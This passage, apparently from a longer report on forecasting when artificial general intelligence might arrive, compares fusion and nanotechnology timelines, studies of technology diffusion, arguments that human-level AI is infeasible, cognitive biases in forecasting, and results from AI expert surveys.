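On 5 December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 192 lasers at a capsule of deuterium and tritium. About 2.05 megajoules of laser energy reached the target, and the fusion reactions released 3.15. It was the first controlled fusion experiment to release more energy than the lasers delivered to the target.

But the lasers took around 300 megajoules from the grid to deliver those two megajoules, so the fusion output was roughly 1% of the electricity used. The facility also had no equipment to turn that output into electricity. A laser power station would need to repeat the shot perhaps ten times a second, using very cheap targets, while the facility managed about one such shot a day at best. Kim Budil, the laboratory's director, said at the announcement that a power plant would probably take a few decades of well-funded work.

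The laboratory had also planned to reach ignition by 2012. It already had the lasers and the money, so the ten-year delay is hard to blame on funding. The physicists' computer models had overestimated how evenly the capsule would collapse.

In the five stages from possible to widely used, the 2022 shot demonstrated a burning fuel capsule, but no one has yet demonstrated a fusion power source. Most companies also cannot simply build on that shot, because they use a different approach. Of the 56 firms in this year's industry survey, 48% use magnetic confinement and only 21% use inertial confinement, as the California lasers do, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says*.

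### The dates companies give now

The Fusion Industry Association, a trade body, has surveyed private firms each year since 2021. According to Banks (2021), in *Fusion industry predicts electricity generation by the 2030s*, most companies in the first survey expected fusion electricity on the grid in that decade. The figures since then are:

- **2023:** 88% expected grid power in the 2030s or before, and 84% expected competitive costs on the same schedule, as the Fusion Industry Association (2024) reported.
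- **2025:** 84% expected grid power before the end of the 2030s, and 53% by 2035, according to World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report*. Jones (2025), in *Fusion energy expected in early 2030s indicates survey*, adds that three of the 53 companies expected it before 2030 and one only after 2045.
- **2026:** 71% expected it "by the 2030s".

The share has fallen, but the drop may mean little because new firms have joined the survey and the wording of the reports varies. Some companies have more ambitious targets. In 2025 Helion still aimed to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems planned a plant in Virginia for the early 2030s.

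In the Fusion Industry Association's *2025 Global Fusion Industry Report* (2025), the association's head, Andrew Holland, wrote that fusion is no longer perpetually twenty years away. He has a point, since the decade in which companies expect fusion has not changed in five years. But a decade is a wide range, and companies that are raising money have good reason to name a near one. In the 2025 survey they still listed neutron-resistant materials, power efficiency and tritium supply as long-term problems, all of which a commercial plant would have to solve.

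Private investors are now testing the reply that fusion mostly lacked funding. Fusion companies raised almost $4.5 billion in the past year, 70% more than the year before, according to Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026). If several well-funded companies deliver electricity in the 2030s, that reply will look much stronger.

### Molecular nanotechnology

In a 1981 paper, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed machines that would build objects by guiding individual molecules into place. He popularized the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he called the machines assemblers. A working assembler could in principle make almost any stable structure, including more assemblers.

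Drexler used the term "exploratory engineering" for designing machines that nobody yet has the tools to build. The designer uses only known physics, leaves generous safety margins and calculates whether the machine would work. Tsiolkovsky's rocket calculations were an early example. If the calculations hold, they show that some future technology could do at least as much as the design. They don't show when, because that depends on which tools people develop first and how hard they try.

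The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the football-shaped carbon molecule C60, thought the machines could not work at all. In *Scientific American* in 2001 he raised two objections:

- **Fat fingers.** To control a chemical reaction, an assembler would have to hold several atoms near the reaction at once. Its fingers are themselves made of atoms, so there isn't room for enough of them.
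- **Sticky fingers.** An atom that bonds to the finger may refuse to let go at the right place.

Smalley also calculated how slowly a single assembler would work. Making about 30 grams of a typical material requires 6 × 10^23 bonds, so one assembler making a billion bonds a second would take 6 × 10^14 seconds, or 19 million years. He acknowledged that assemblers that copied themselves would remove this problem, but they would still have the problem with the fingers.

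Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. Ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, already build proteins to a plan without holding every atom. Smalley replied in their 2003 exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News* that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and can't produce steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler would need a different chemistry to make those, and nobody had demonstrated one. The ribosome therefore shows that some molecular manufacturing is possible, but not everything Drexler proposed.

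A US National Research Council committee that reviewed the subject in 2006 concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency such systems might eventually reach, or which research would lead to them. A forecaster who cannot estimate those things has little basis for predicting a date, even if Drexler is right about the physics.

Forty years after *Engines of Creation*, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. That doesn't prove Smalley right, because most money for "nanotechnology" went to new materials, chemistry and electronics, and very little to Drexler's machines. Drexler's 1981 paper had suggested starting by designing new proteins. More than twenty years later, in 2003, researchers made the first protein with a fold unknown in nature. Protein design is now a thriving field, but Dreyfus's monkey should make people cautious about calling it the first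 step towards an assembler.

### How long inventions take to spread

Fusion and nanotechnology are only two cases, and a sceptic chose them, but broader samples also show long waits. For example, Gross and colleagues found waits of 20 to almost 70 years for the 13 innovations they studied.

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. The lag ranged from more than a century for steam and motor ships to under ten years for the internet. Records of the first use in each country are often missing, so they inferred the date from the shape of the later growth curve.

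The two figures are similar but measure different things. Gross and colleagues followed each innovation until it was widely used, while Comin and Hobijn estimated when each country began to use it. Their average includes many poor countries that started late, so an inventor in a rich country might see a new machine on sale long before 45 years had passed.

Comin and Hobijn also found that newer technologies spread faster, which is a reason not to use the old average for anything new. Software in particular needs no factory in each country. But neither study covers the wait before invention, which matters most for a technology nobody has built.

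Both samples also leave out technologies that never arrived. According to a review in Physics World, the scientist Vaclav Smil's *Invention and Innovation* (2023) sorts failed inventions into those that caused problems, those that disappointed and those that "remain unattained". The last group includes controlled fusion, travel through near-vacuum tubes and cereal crops that make their own nitrogen fertiliser. A study that counts only completed technologies would still exclude fusion. The averages are therefore too short as a guide to everything that people once thought possible, though nobody knows by how much.

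### The bicycle

An invention can go unbuilt for centuries after people have the skills to make it. In 1817 the German inventor Karl Drais built a two-wheeled wooden running machine, which the rider pushed along with his feet. A good medieval wheelwright could probably have made one. Pedals on the front wheel followed in the 1860s. The Rover of 1885 had the basic layout of a modern bicycle, with a chain to the back wheel and two wheels of similar size.

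Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, examined the delay in a 2019 essay. A comfortable bicycle needs smooth roads, strong light metal and good bearings, and most of those came late. Earlier inventors had also spent their time on heavy, muscle-powered four-wheeled carriages, which were hopeless on hills. These facts explain part of the delay, but not why nobody built Drais's wooden machine earlier. Crawford thinks a society's wealth and culture matter too, because people need spare time and money to tinker, and some reason to think it will be worthwhile.

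John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733 let one weaver throw the thread across a wide cloth by pulling a cord. It consisted mostly of wood and string, and it had been physically possible for the thousands of years that people had been weaving. Better cloth-making was also worth a great deal of money. The invention still took millennia because, for most of that time, apparently nobody was trying to change the loom in that way.

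These examples suggest caution about the effort term in the W/r model. High demand for a technology doesn't guarantee that anyone is working on it. This worry is now weak for AGI, since some of the richest companies in the world are openly working on it.

### Technologies people declined

People also hold back from things they know how to do. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has collected examples of "resisted technological temptations", technologies that looked very valuable but that people chose not to pursue or use, at least for a time. Its case studies include nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate) and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. Katja Grace, who founded the group, adds that US regulators blocked human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about half a million people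 a year.

The group started the project partly to find out whether people could choose to slow down AI, so it was looking for refusals and was likely to find some. The reasons for a refusal are also hard to separate. American utilities stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s because of public opposition and regulation, but also because costs had risen and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected.

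Friedman's argument that a technology needs only one willing country applies here. France built more than fifty reactors while American orders stopped, and in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies despite a broad scientific consensus against it. So a refusal in one place often delays a technology there without stopping it elsewhere. Human cloning is a partial exception. Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996 and a Chinese team announced cloned monkeys in 2018, yet there is still no confirmed case of a cloned person. However, few people badly want to clone a person, and a technology is much easier to refuse when there is little money to be made from it.

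## The case that human-level AI is not practically possible

Most critics who expect AGI to take a long time accept that people could eventually build it. Other critics deny this, and if they are right, there is no date to forecast. In the W/r model, the remaining work W would be too large for any realistic amount of effort to finish.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that nobody will ever have a mathematical model of the mind good enough to build a mind from. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, instead offer a proof that learning from examples to behave like a person takes an impossible amount of computation.

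Both arguments are that people cannot find the right program, and neither appeals to a soul or to anything outside physics. Landgrebe and Smith call their position a strict form of materialism, and van Rooij and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that thinking is a kind of computation. On either argument, human-level AI might be physically possible but would never become technically feasible, in terms of the five stages.

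### Minds as systems that nobody can model

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith make this case in their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They distinguish systems that explicit equations can describe from what they call complex systems, such as living things, which evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings and behave differently in different contexts. They argue that mathematics can describe complex systems only partially and for limited purposes. They conclude that faster chips would make no difference, since computers can only run the models people give them or help them find.

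The formal part of the argument uses the concept of an **ergodic** process, in which following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with an example from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each toss of a fair coin multiplies a gambler's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. Averaged over many gamblers, wealth grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05. But a gambler who wins half the tosses loses about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. If everyone starts with $100, then after 100 rounds the typical gambler has about 50 cents, while a few enormous winners raise the expected average to about $13,000.

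Machine learning adjusts a program until it makes few errors on past examples. Statistical theory guarantees similar results on new cases only if those cases come from the same distribution as the past examples. Landgrebe and Smith think human life never meets this condition. The context and the speakers' intentions keep changing in a conversation, for example, so past conversations are not a representative sample of future ones.

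The coin game also shows a weakness in this argument, because it isn't ergodic, yet two lines of arithmetic describe it accurately. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example doesn't carry over to real complex systems, so their argument depends mostly on their separate claim that mathematics cannot capture such systems.

A system can also work without a guarantee that it will. People learn only from the past too, and they manage. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the brain can respond well to situations it has never prepared for, which is what they mean by intelligence. So at least one physical system copes with a non-ergodic world. Their conclusion requires that nobody will ever find out how the brain does this or discover another way. That is a prediction about future knowledge, like Comte's about the chemistry of the stars.

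### Can a computer simulate a brain?

The usual objection to arguments like this is that brains are physical and computers can simulate physical things. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed that a simple idealised computer could do any calculation a person could do by following fixed rules. In 1985 David Deutsch extended this idea to matter, proposing that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. People now call this the **Church-Turing-Deutsch principle**. An ordinary computer can't strictly do this for quantum systems, so Deutsch described a quantum computer that could. If the principle is true and the brain is a finite physical system, some possible computer could do whatever a brain does.

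Landgrebe and Smith give three answers:

- The principle is a conjecture about physics, and nobody has proved it.
- A simulation needs the right equations and the exact starting state. For a brain, that means about 10^26 interacting particles, plus the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information.
- Even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one course of events, and would not predict what happens in an open environment.

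The first answer is correct, but it only removes a proof that AGI is possible. The second is the strongest. Recording just a position and a velocity for each particle would take about 5 × 10^27 bytes, far more than all the world's data centres can hold, and nobody knows how to take the measurements. So copying a brain particle by particle looks hopeless. That leaves coarser simulations and machines that work in some other way, just as the Wright brothers built a plane without simulating a bird.

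The third answer sets a standard for machines that people don't meet. A person's life is also a single course of events, and people can't predict an open environment very well. An exact simulation of a good accountant could do the accounts even though it would know no more about the future than the accountant does.

Supporters of neural networks also cite theorems showing that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith reply that these theorems don't show that training will ever find the right settings. They are right, because the theorems are existence proofs in the original mathematical sense.

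### What test scores can settle

Another objection is that AI systems are already acquiring general ability, as their rising scores on standard tests show. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the tests are unreliable. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, in which AI systems try to fix real faults in software. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had checked 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions, which suggests that those solutions were in their training data.

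A model that has seen the answers scores too high, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which makes scores too low. Landgrebe and Smith also cite a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which leading models scored roughly 23% when it came out in 2025, against more than 70% for comparable models on the older one. They acknowledge that the newer test has harder tasks, so leaked answers explain only part of the gap.

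They also admit that bad tests don't prove their case. A flawed test can't show whether a machine has reached AGI. They claim that no machine ever will, and flaws in particular tests are poor evidence for a claim about every possible machine.

### A proof that learning to act human is intractable

Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, and her colleagues imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia. She can collect as many error-free examples as she likes of what people do in different situations. She can also use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task, which the researchers call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program that behaves roughly as people do.

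In the formal version, a situation s is a string of up to n bits, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. B_s is the smaller set of behaviours that people might show in situation s. Dr. Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit, for which

probability that A(s) is in B_s ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the score a program would get by guessing. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time. The term ε(n) is a small margin above that score, which may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time she tries, as long as her chance of success is not negligible.

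Van Rooij and colleagues prove that even this modest task is intractable, which means that no method can do it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. It goes as follows:

1. Someone supplies bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to tell which.
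2. Suppose a fast method for AI-by-Learning existed. Run it on these strings, treating them as situations and the labels as behaviours, and test the resulting program on fresh examples.
3. If the program beats chance, the first case holds. If repeated attempts all fail, the second almost certainly does.
4. So a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result.

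Like most results of this kind, the theorem depends on the unproven but widely believed assumption that certain hard problems have no fast solution. To illustrate intractability, if the work doubled with every extra bit, a situation described in 300 bits (fewer than forty characters of ordinary text) would take about 10^90 steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and they call such systems "decoys". They argue that building the mind in pieces wouldn't help, because a fast way to make and join the pieces would also be a fast way to make the whole. Van Rooij went further in the Dutch trade magazine Computable, calling AGI with human-level cognition "impossible".

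### Replies to the proof

The theorem still applies if engineers need only an approximation, as people often object, because Dr. Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better than guessing.

Guerzhoy (2024) makes a much more serious reply, about the data, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. He attacks the assumption that human behaviour could follow any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. The proof needs this assumption because Dr. Ingenia's method has to work on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people. Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, chess players nearly always make legal moves, and people's sentences mostly follow a grammar. A method could learn behaviour like this and still fail on Hirahara's strings.

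Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, shows the problem by applying the same proof to a different task. Replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, doesn't change the mathematics, so the proof would also imply that learning to label those photographs is intractable. But neural networks learned to do that more than a decade ago. The same reasoning would even imply that it is intractable to learn whether a picture is mostly dark or mostly light.

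The proof therefore shows that for any learning method, some distribution exists that the method can't learn in a reasonable time. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is one of those distributions. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling one logic puzzle hard because puzzles of that type can be hard. He also rejects the claim that the real task must be at least as hard as the idealised one. Perfect data make Dr. Ingenia's job easier than a real engineer's, but having to handle any distribution may make it much harder.

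Every practical learning method also has built-in preferences for some patterns over others, called inductive biases. The first networks to do well on ImageNet, for example, had a design suited to natural images. A report on the Dutch site Neerlandistiek (2024) about a talk by van Rooij gives the theorem with a condition: learning a model of human cognition is hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers routinely make such assumptions, but nobody knows whether they will find ones good enough for AGI.

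The theorem's defenders could try to show that some human behaviour is unlearnable. People can follow almost any set of instructions, including those for encrypting a message. Guerzhoy agrees that no one could learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, but no one needs an AI system to do this. People also have small working memories and mostly follow known procedures, many of which programmers have already written as code. He claims only that the question is still open, not that he has proved human behaviour is learnable.

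Acting like a person is also different from doing a person's work. Chess programs beat every human player while choosing moves that few people would consider. Most forecasters use "AGI" to mean a system that matches people's results, so even a sound proof that human-like behaviour is infeasible might not rule out AGI.

### The brain as an existence proof

In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) uses the existence of people to argue against claims of intractability. Physical processes on Earth produced beings that use language. If producing such beings is intractable, then either this happened through exponentially unlikely luck, or the assumption that hard problems have no fast solutions is false. He thinks it is more reasonable to doubt the assumption.

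But evolution may have solved a different problem from Dr. Ingenia's, because it didn't have to match a pattern of behaviour fixed in advance, as she does. Whatever the people it produced did became human behaviour. The theorem is therefore compatible with the existence of people. But AI developers don't have to match a fixed pattern either, so this defence makes the theorem less relevant to AGI.

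The brain shows that a physical system can have general intelligence and run on only about 20 watts, but it doesn't show what an equally capable silicon machine would cost to run, or how much it would cost to find the design. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey mostly hostile to the sceptics, lists among their arguments that evolution used an amount of computation that is hard to replicate.

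Engineers also lack a full account of how the brain works. Ozkirli (2025), in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping*, observes that neuroscientists have spent nearly two centuries trying to match behaviour to measurements of the brain, with few robust results, and argues that the task may be too complex. If so, engineers might never be able to copy the brain's method and would have to find their own. The pace of evolution is no better a guide to how long that would take than it was in Chalmers's argument.

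### What would count against each side

Landgrebe and Smith make a testable prediction that machines will fail on sequences absent from their training data when tests use constantly renewed material that developers can't train for. Taken literally, this is already false, because chatbots routinely handle sentences nobody has written before. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean new kinds of situation. In 2025, AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. This counts somewhat against their prediction, because the problems are new each year, though they resemble older ones.

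A system that did a varied job well for years, while the job kept changing, would be much stronger evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's argument. But they also doubt that anyone can design a test that developers won't learn to game, so they could dismiss almost any success as the result of a bad test. To prevent that, they would need to say in advance which test they would accept.

Van Rooij and colleagues' argument has a similar problem. They write that if an AI system seems very human-like to you, "you are not testing it critically enough". If every success shows that the test was too easy, no result can count against their argument. But their theorem does suggest a measurable pattern, in which the data and computing needed to stay even slightly human-like should grow explosively as situations become more complex. If these requirements grew only modestly over a wide range of situations,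 that would be good evidence that human behaviour isn't one of the worst cases.

People who argue from the brain also have to say what would change their minds. The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle would be in doubt if brains turned out to depend on a process that no computer can simulate, as the physicist Roger Penrose has proposed. A proof that human behaviour, given its actual structure, is intractable to learn would count heavily against building AGI from human data. Without such a proof, the strongest evidence would be many years in which much more computing power, more data and new methods brought no improvement on unfamiliar problems. The brain would still show that general intelligence is physically possible, but it would be much harder to believe that people can build it.

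## How experts and the public turn possibility into dates

Most people who forecast AI accept that AGI is possible, but they give dates ranging from the next few years to the next century. Some of them may assume that because someone could build it, someone will build it soon.

Most of the evidence on how people turn possibility into dates is indirect. Researchers could easily test this directly by telling one group that a technology breaks no law of nature, not telling a second group, and asking both when they expect it to arrive. Psychologists have mostly tested related questions, such as how long people expect their own work to take and whether imagining an event makes it seem more likely. Pollsters ask people for dates but seldom ask for their reasons.

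### Agreement on "possible", disagreement on "when"

People who agree that a technology is possible still disagree about when it will arrive. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, report a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013 that asked 170 people, most of them AI researchers, when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Only about 4% answered "never" when asked for the year by which the odds would be even. The median answer was 2040, but the average was 2081 because some people gave dates centuries away.

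AI Impacts found another split in its first survey of AI researchers, in 2016. Those who had studied in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in about 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected this to take about 74 years. Both groups published at the same conferences and had access to the same results.

More recent interviews show the same pattern. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers mostly described the same route to automated AI research, in which AI first speeds up programming, then takes over parts of a project, and finally runs whole research cycles. All but two were comfortable discussing an "intelligence explosion", where AI systems rapidly improve AI, as though it would follow naturally, but they differed widely on when it would happen and how fast.

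*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces such disagreements to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead a prediction should look, and what path technology follows over the long term. Someone who answers yes to the first question still needs answers to the other two to arrive at a date. For example, the historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 that coal output kept doubling, and he later used a curve to predict that technological progress would become almost vertical by 2025. Fisher and Severini analysed published arguments and did not measure anyone's beliefs, so they show how a forecaster could reach a date, but not how often forecasters reason that way.

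### Imagining and explaining an event

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then rated his victory as more likely than the others did.

Explaining an event has a similar effect. In a 1977 experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues, students read the case history of a real psychiatric patient and explained why a later event in the patient's life, such as a suicide or a campaign for political office, might have happened. Even after the researchers told them that nobody knew whether the event had happened, these students judged it more likely than other students did.

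Professional forecasters make related mistakes. At a forecasting congress in 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professionals how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations completely in 1983. They asked a second group how likely the Soviet Union was to both invade Poland and suspend relations with the United States. The second group's typical estimate was higher, 0.47% compared with 0.14%, even though an invasion and a suspension together cannot be more probable than a suspension alone. The invasion made a suspension easier to believe by supplying a cause.

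Someone who reads a detailed account of how AGI might arrive, with a cause for each step, is in much the same position as that second group. Each added step should make the whole story less probable, but may make the reader more confident in it.

Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Imagining it made the students think they were more likely to catch it when the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely when the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Newcomb, who asked how a pilot could stop without falling, may have doubted the aeroplane because he couldn't picture a landing.

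In these experiments, people judged how likely an event was, usually within minutes of the exercise, but never predicted when an invention would arrive. The results make it plausible that people predict too early a date for a technology they can picture vividly, such as a household robot, but they also suggest that people predict too late a date for one nobody can picture.

Distance in time may also affect forecasts. In 1998 Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope asked students how willing they would be to choose assignments that varied in interest and difficulty. Difficulty mattered more when the assignment was due soon, and interest mattered more when it was about two months away. If people judge technologies in the same way, they will think mainly about how useful a distant invention would be and neglect how hard it is to build. They would then overestimate how much demand can do to bring it about.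 But two months is much shorter than the decades covered by technology forecasts, and the students were choosing assignments rather than predicting inventions.

### The planning fallacy

People usually underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. Kahneman and Tversky named this the **planning fallacy** in the 1970s.

In the best-known study, from 1994, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses.

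| Estimate or result | Average time |
|---|---|
| If everything went as well as possible | 27.4 days |
| Students' realistic prediction | 33.9 days |
| If everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 days |
| Actual time | 55.5 days |

The typical thesis took longer than the students' worst-case estimate, and only about 30% of the students finished by the date they had predicted. Giving probabilities didn't help much in another study, where students named dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure they would finish an academic project. Only 13% finished by the first date, 19% by the second and 45% by the third.

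People making these predictions mostly think about their plan for the work and seldom about how earlier work went. A plan lists the steps that someone can foresee, so it leaves out problems such as a computer breaking or a source turning out to be wrong. An inventor's plan also leaves out unforeseen obstacles.

But the planning fallacy concerns people's *own* tasks. When Buehler and his colleagues asked observers to predict when someone else would finish, the observers tended to overestimate how long it would take. If the fallacy applies to inventions at all, it suggests that developers will name dates that are too early and that outsiders may name dates that are too late. It doesn't show that people in general expect technologies too soon. The Wright brothers' critics fit the pattern for outsiders, but Wilbur, a developer, was also too pessimistic in 1901.

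Students writing a thesis know that other people have finished one, and roughly how, but nobody has built AGI, so its developers have no list of steps from earlier cases. It is unclear whether this makes the error in their forecasts larger or just less predictable.

### Why specialists may expect technology sooner

Governments have often asked large panels of specialists when new technologies would arrive. In a **Delphi survey**, organisers ask experts the same questions in several rounds and show them the group's answers in between. The Austrian economist Gunther Tichy used Germany's 1993 survey and Austria's 1998 survey to compare respondents who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly with those who rated it lower.

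Tichy found in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* that the more expertise people claimed, the more optimistic they were. He attributed this to the top group's involvement in the work and to their underestimating how hard it is to turn a working idea into a product and get people to use it. He did not attribute it to boasting, because he thought self-rating was a sound way to identify experts. Experts in business were also more optimistic than those in universities.

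Tichy's explanation addresses the step from "possible" to "soon" more directly than the laboratory experiments do. In terms of the five stages, his specialists understand the early ones very well and pay too little attention to delivery and diffusion. But comparing the two groups' forecasts is not enough to show which group was right, since the less specialised experts could have been too pessimistic. Finding out requires checking how many of the forecast technologies arrived on time.

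Magne Jørgensen and colleagues found that software professionals with more relevant experience tended to give somewhat less optimistic and more accurate estimates of how much work a project needed. Programmers can learn from their estimates because they find out within months whether they were right, while someone who predicts a technology thirty years ahead may have retired by then.

Self-interest is another possible cause. In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg examined why forecasts for roads and railways are so inaccurate. Rail projects in his sample cost about 45% more than planned on average and carried about half the expected passengers. If poor data or methods were the only cause, overestimates and underestimates should roughly cancel out, and forecasts should improve as methods do, but neither happened. The remaining explanations are honest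 optimism and deliberate understatement by people who want a project approved, and both produce the same early dates.

The median member of one panel of AI experts expects much less progress than the heads of leading AI companies do, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site. This fits Tichy's finding that involvement and a business role go with optimism. But the company heads have also seen unreleased systems, and people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to found or join a company trying to build it. In February 2026, 59 attendees at a meeting on existential risk gave a median year of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI. Many of them probably chose their careers because they expected AGI early.

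### Two dates from the same AI researchers

AI Impacts has run the largest series of surveys on when AI will match people. In the October 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues took part. The organisers used two descriptions of the goal:

- **High-level machine intelligence:** unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers.
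- **Full automation of labour:** every *occupation* is fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

The researchers' combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for machines that could do every task, and in 2116 for machines that could do every occupation. These dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation.

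AI Impacts told participants in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) to "think feasibility, not adoption" for both questions. This wording doesn't support the description by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, who write that the first question is about capability, while full automation, the subject of the second, requires economic deployment as well. Some participants may have thought about adoption anyway, since "full automation of labour" brings to mind a world without jobs.

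Earlier questions may also have affected the answers. Participants who got the occupation question had first given dates for particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Psychologists have found that listing the parts of a project makes people expect it to take longer. A researcher can answer the abstract question about "every task" by thinking about the general progress of AI, but might remember dozens of difficulties after thinking about surgery. Nobody has shown that this accounts for the gap, and the survey team wrote that it did not know the cause.

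In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asked whether participants really expected people to have AI that is better at everything and "then effectively sit on that for several generations". More likely, few of them had compared the two dates, because AI Impacts put the questions to different participants and most never had to reconcile the answers.

Smaller changes of wording also affect forecasts. AI Impacts asked some participants for the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked others for the chance within a fixed number of years, such as 10 or 20. Answers to the second question tended to imply later dates. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years.

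Each participant gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers draw a smooth curve through the three points, average everyone's curves, and read off the year at which the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and combining the curves both require judgement. The resulting year, 2047, summarises very different opinions and may not be close to what many participants believe.

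### How the dates have moved

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The table gives the year each round's combined forecast reached 50%.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2136 | about 75 |
| 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 | about 105 |
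| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The latest survey round went to 19,874 addresses and drew 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, Portfolio reports. The organisers then removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. They thought the sample probably had too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues the survey drew on. If those researchers expect AGI sooner, the sample's dates are later than the whole field's would be. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published.

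People who think a lot about AGI might be more willing to answer such a survey, which would push the dates the other way. For the 2023 round, the organisers compared groups of researchers and found that most had responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about traits such as region and seniority, but the organisers could not check whether people who did not reply held different opinions.

The change between rounds is the best evidence that researchers don't base their dates on possibility alone. What physics allows did not change between 2022 and 2023, and presumably few researchers changed their minds about it. Yet the "every task" date became about 13 years earlier in 14 months. OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4 in that time, so the obvious explanation is that researchers had seen what new systems could do. Excitement may also have contributed, but if so, it was excitement about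 what had been demonstrated.

The two columns are also evidence against any simple account of expert optimism. Someone could quote 2042 to show that AI researchers jump from "possible" to "soon", or 2098 to show the opposite. Both dates are the researchers' forecasts of when something would become *feasible*.

### A panel with a stricter definition

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, surveys a regular group of computer scientists, economists and other specialists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that the survey is meant to track what experts and the public believe about AI's abilities and effects. The institute also surveys **superforecasters**, people with unusually good records at predicting events of many kinds.

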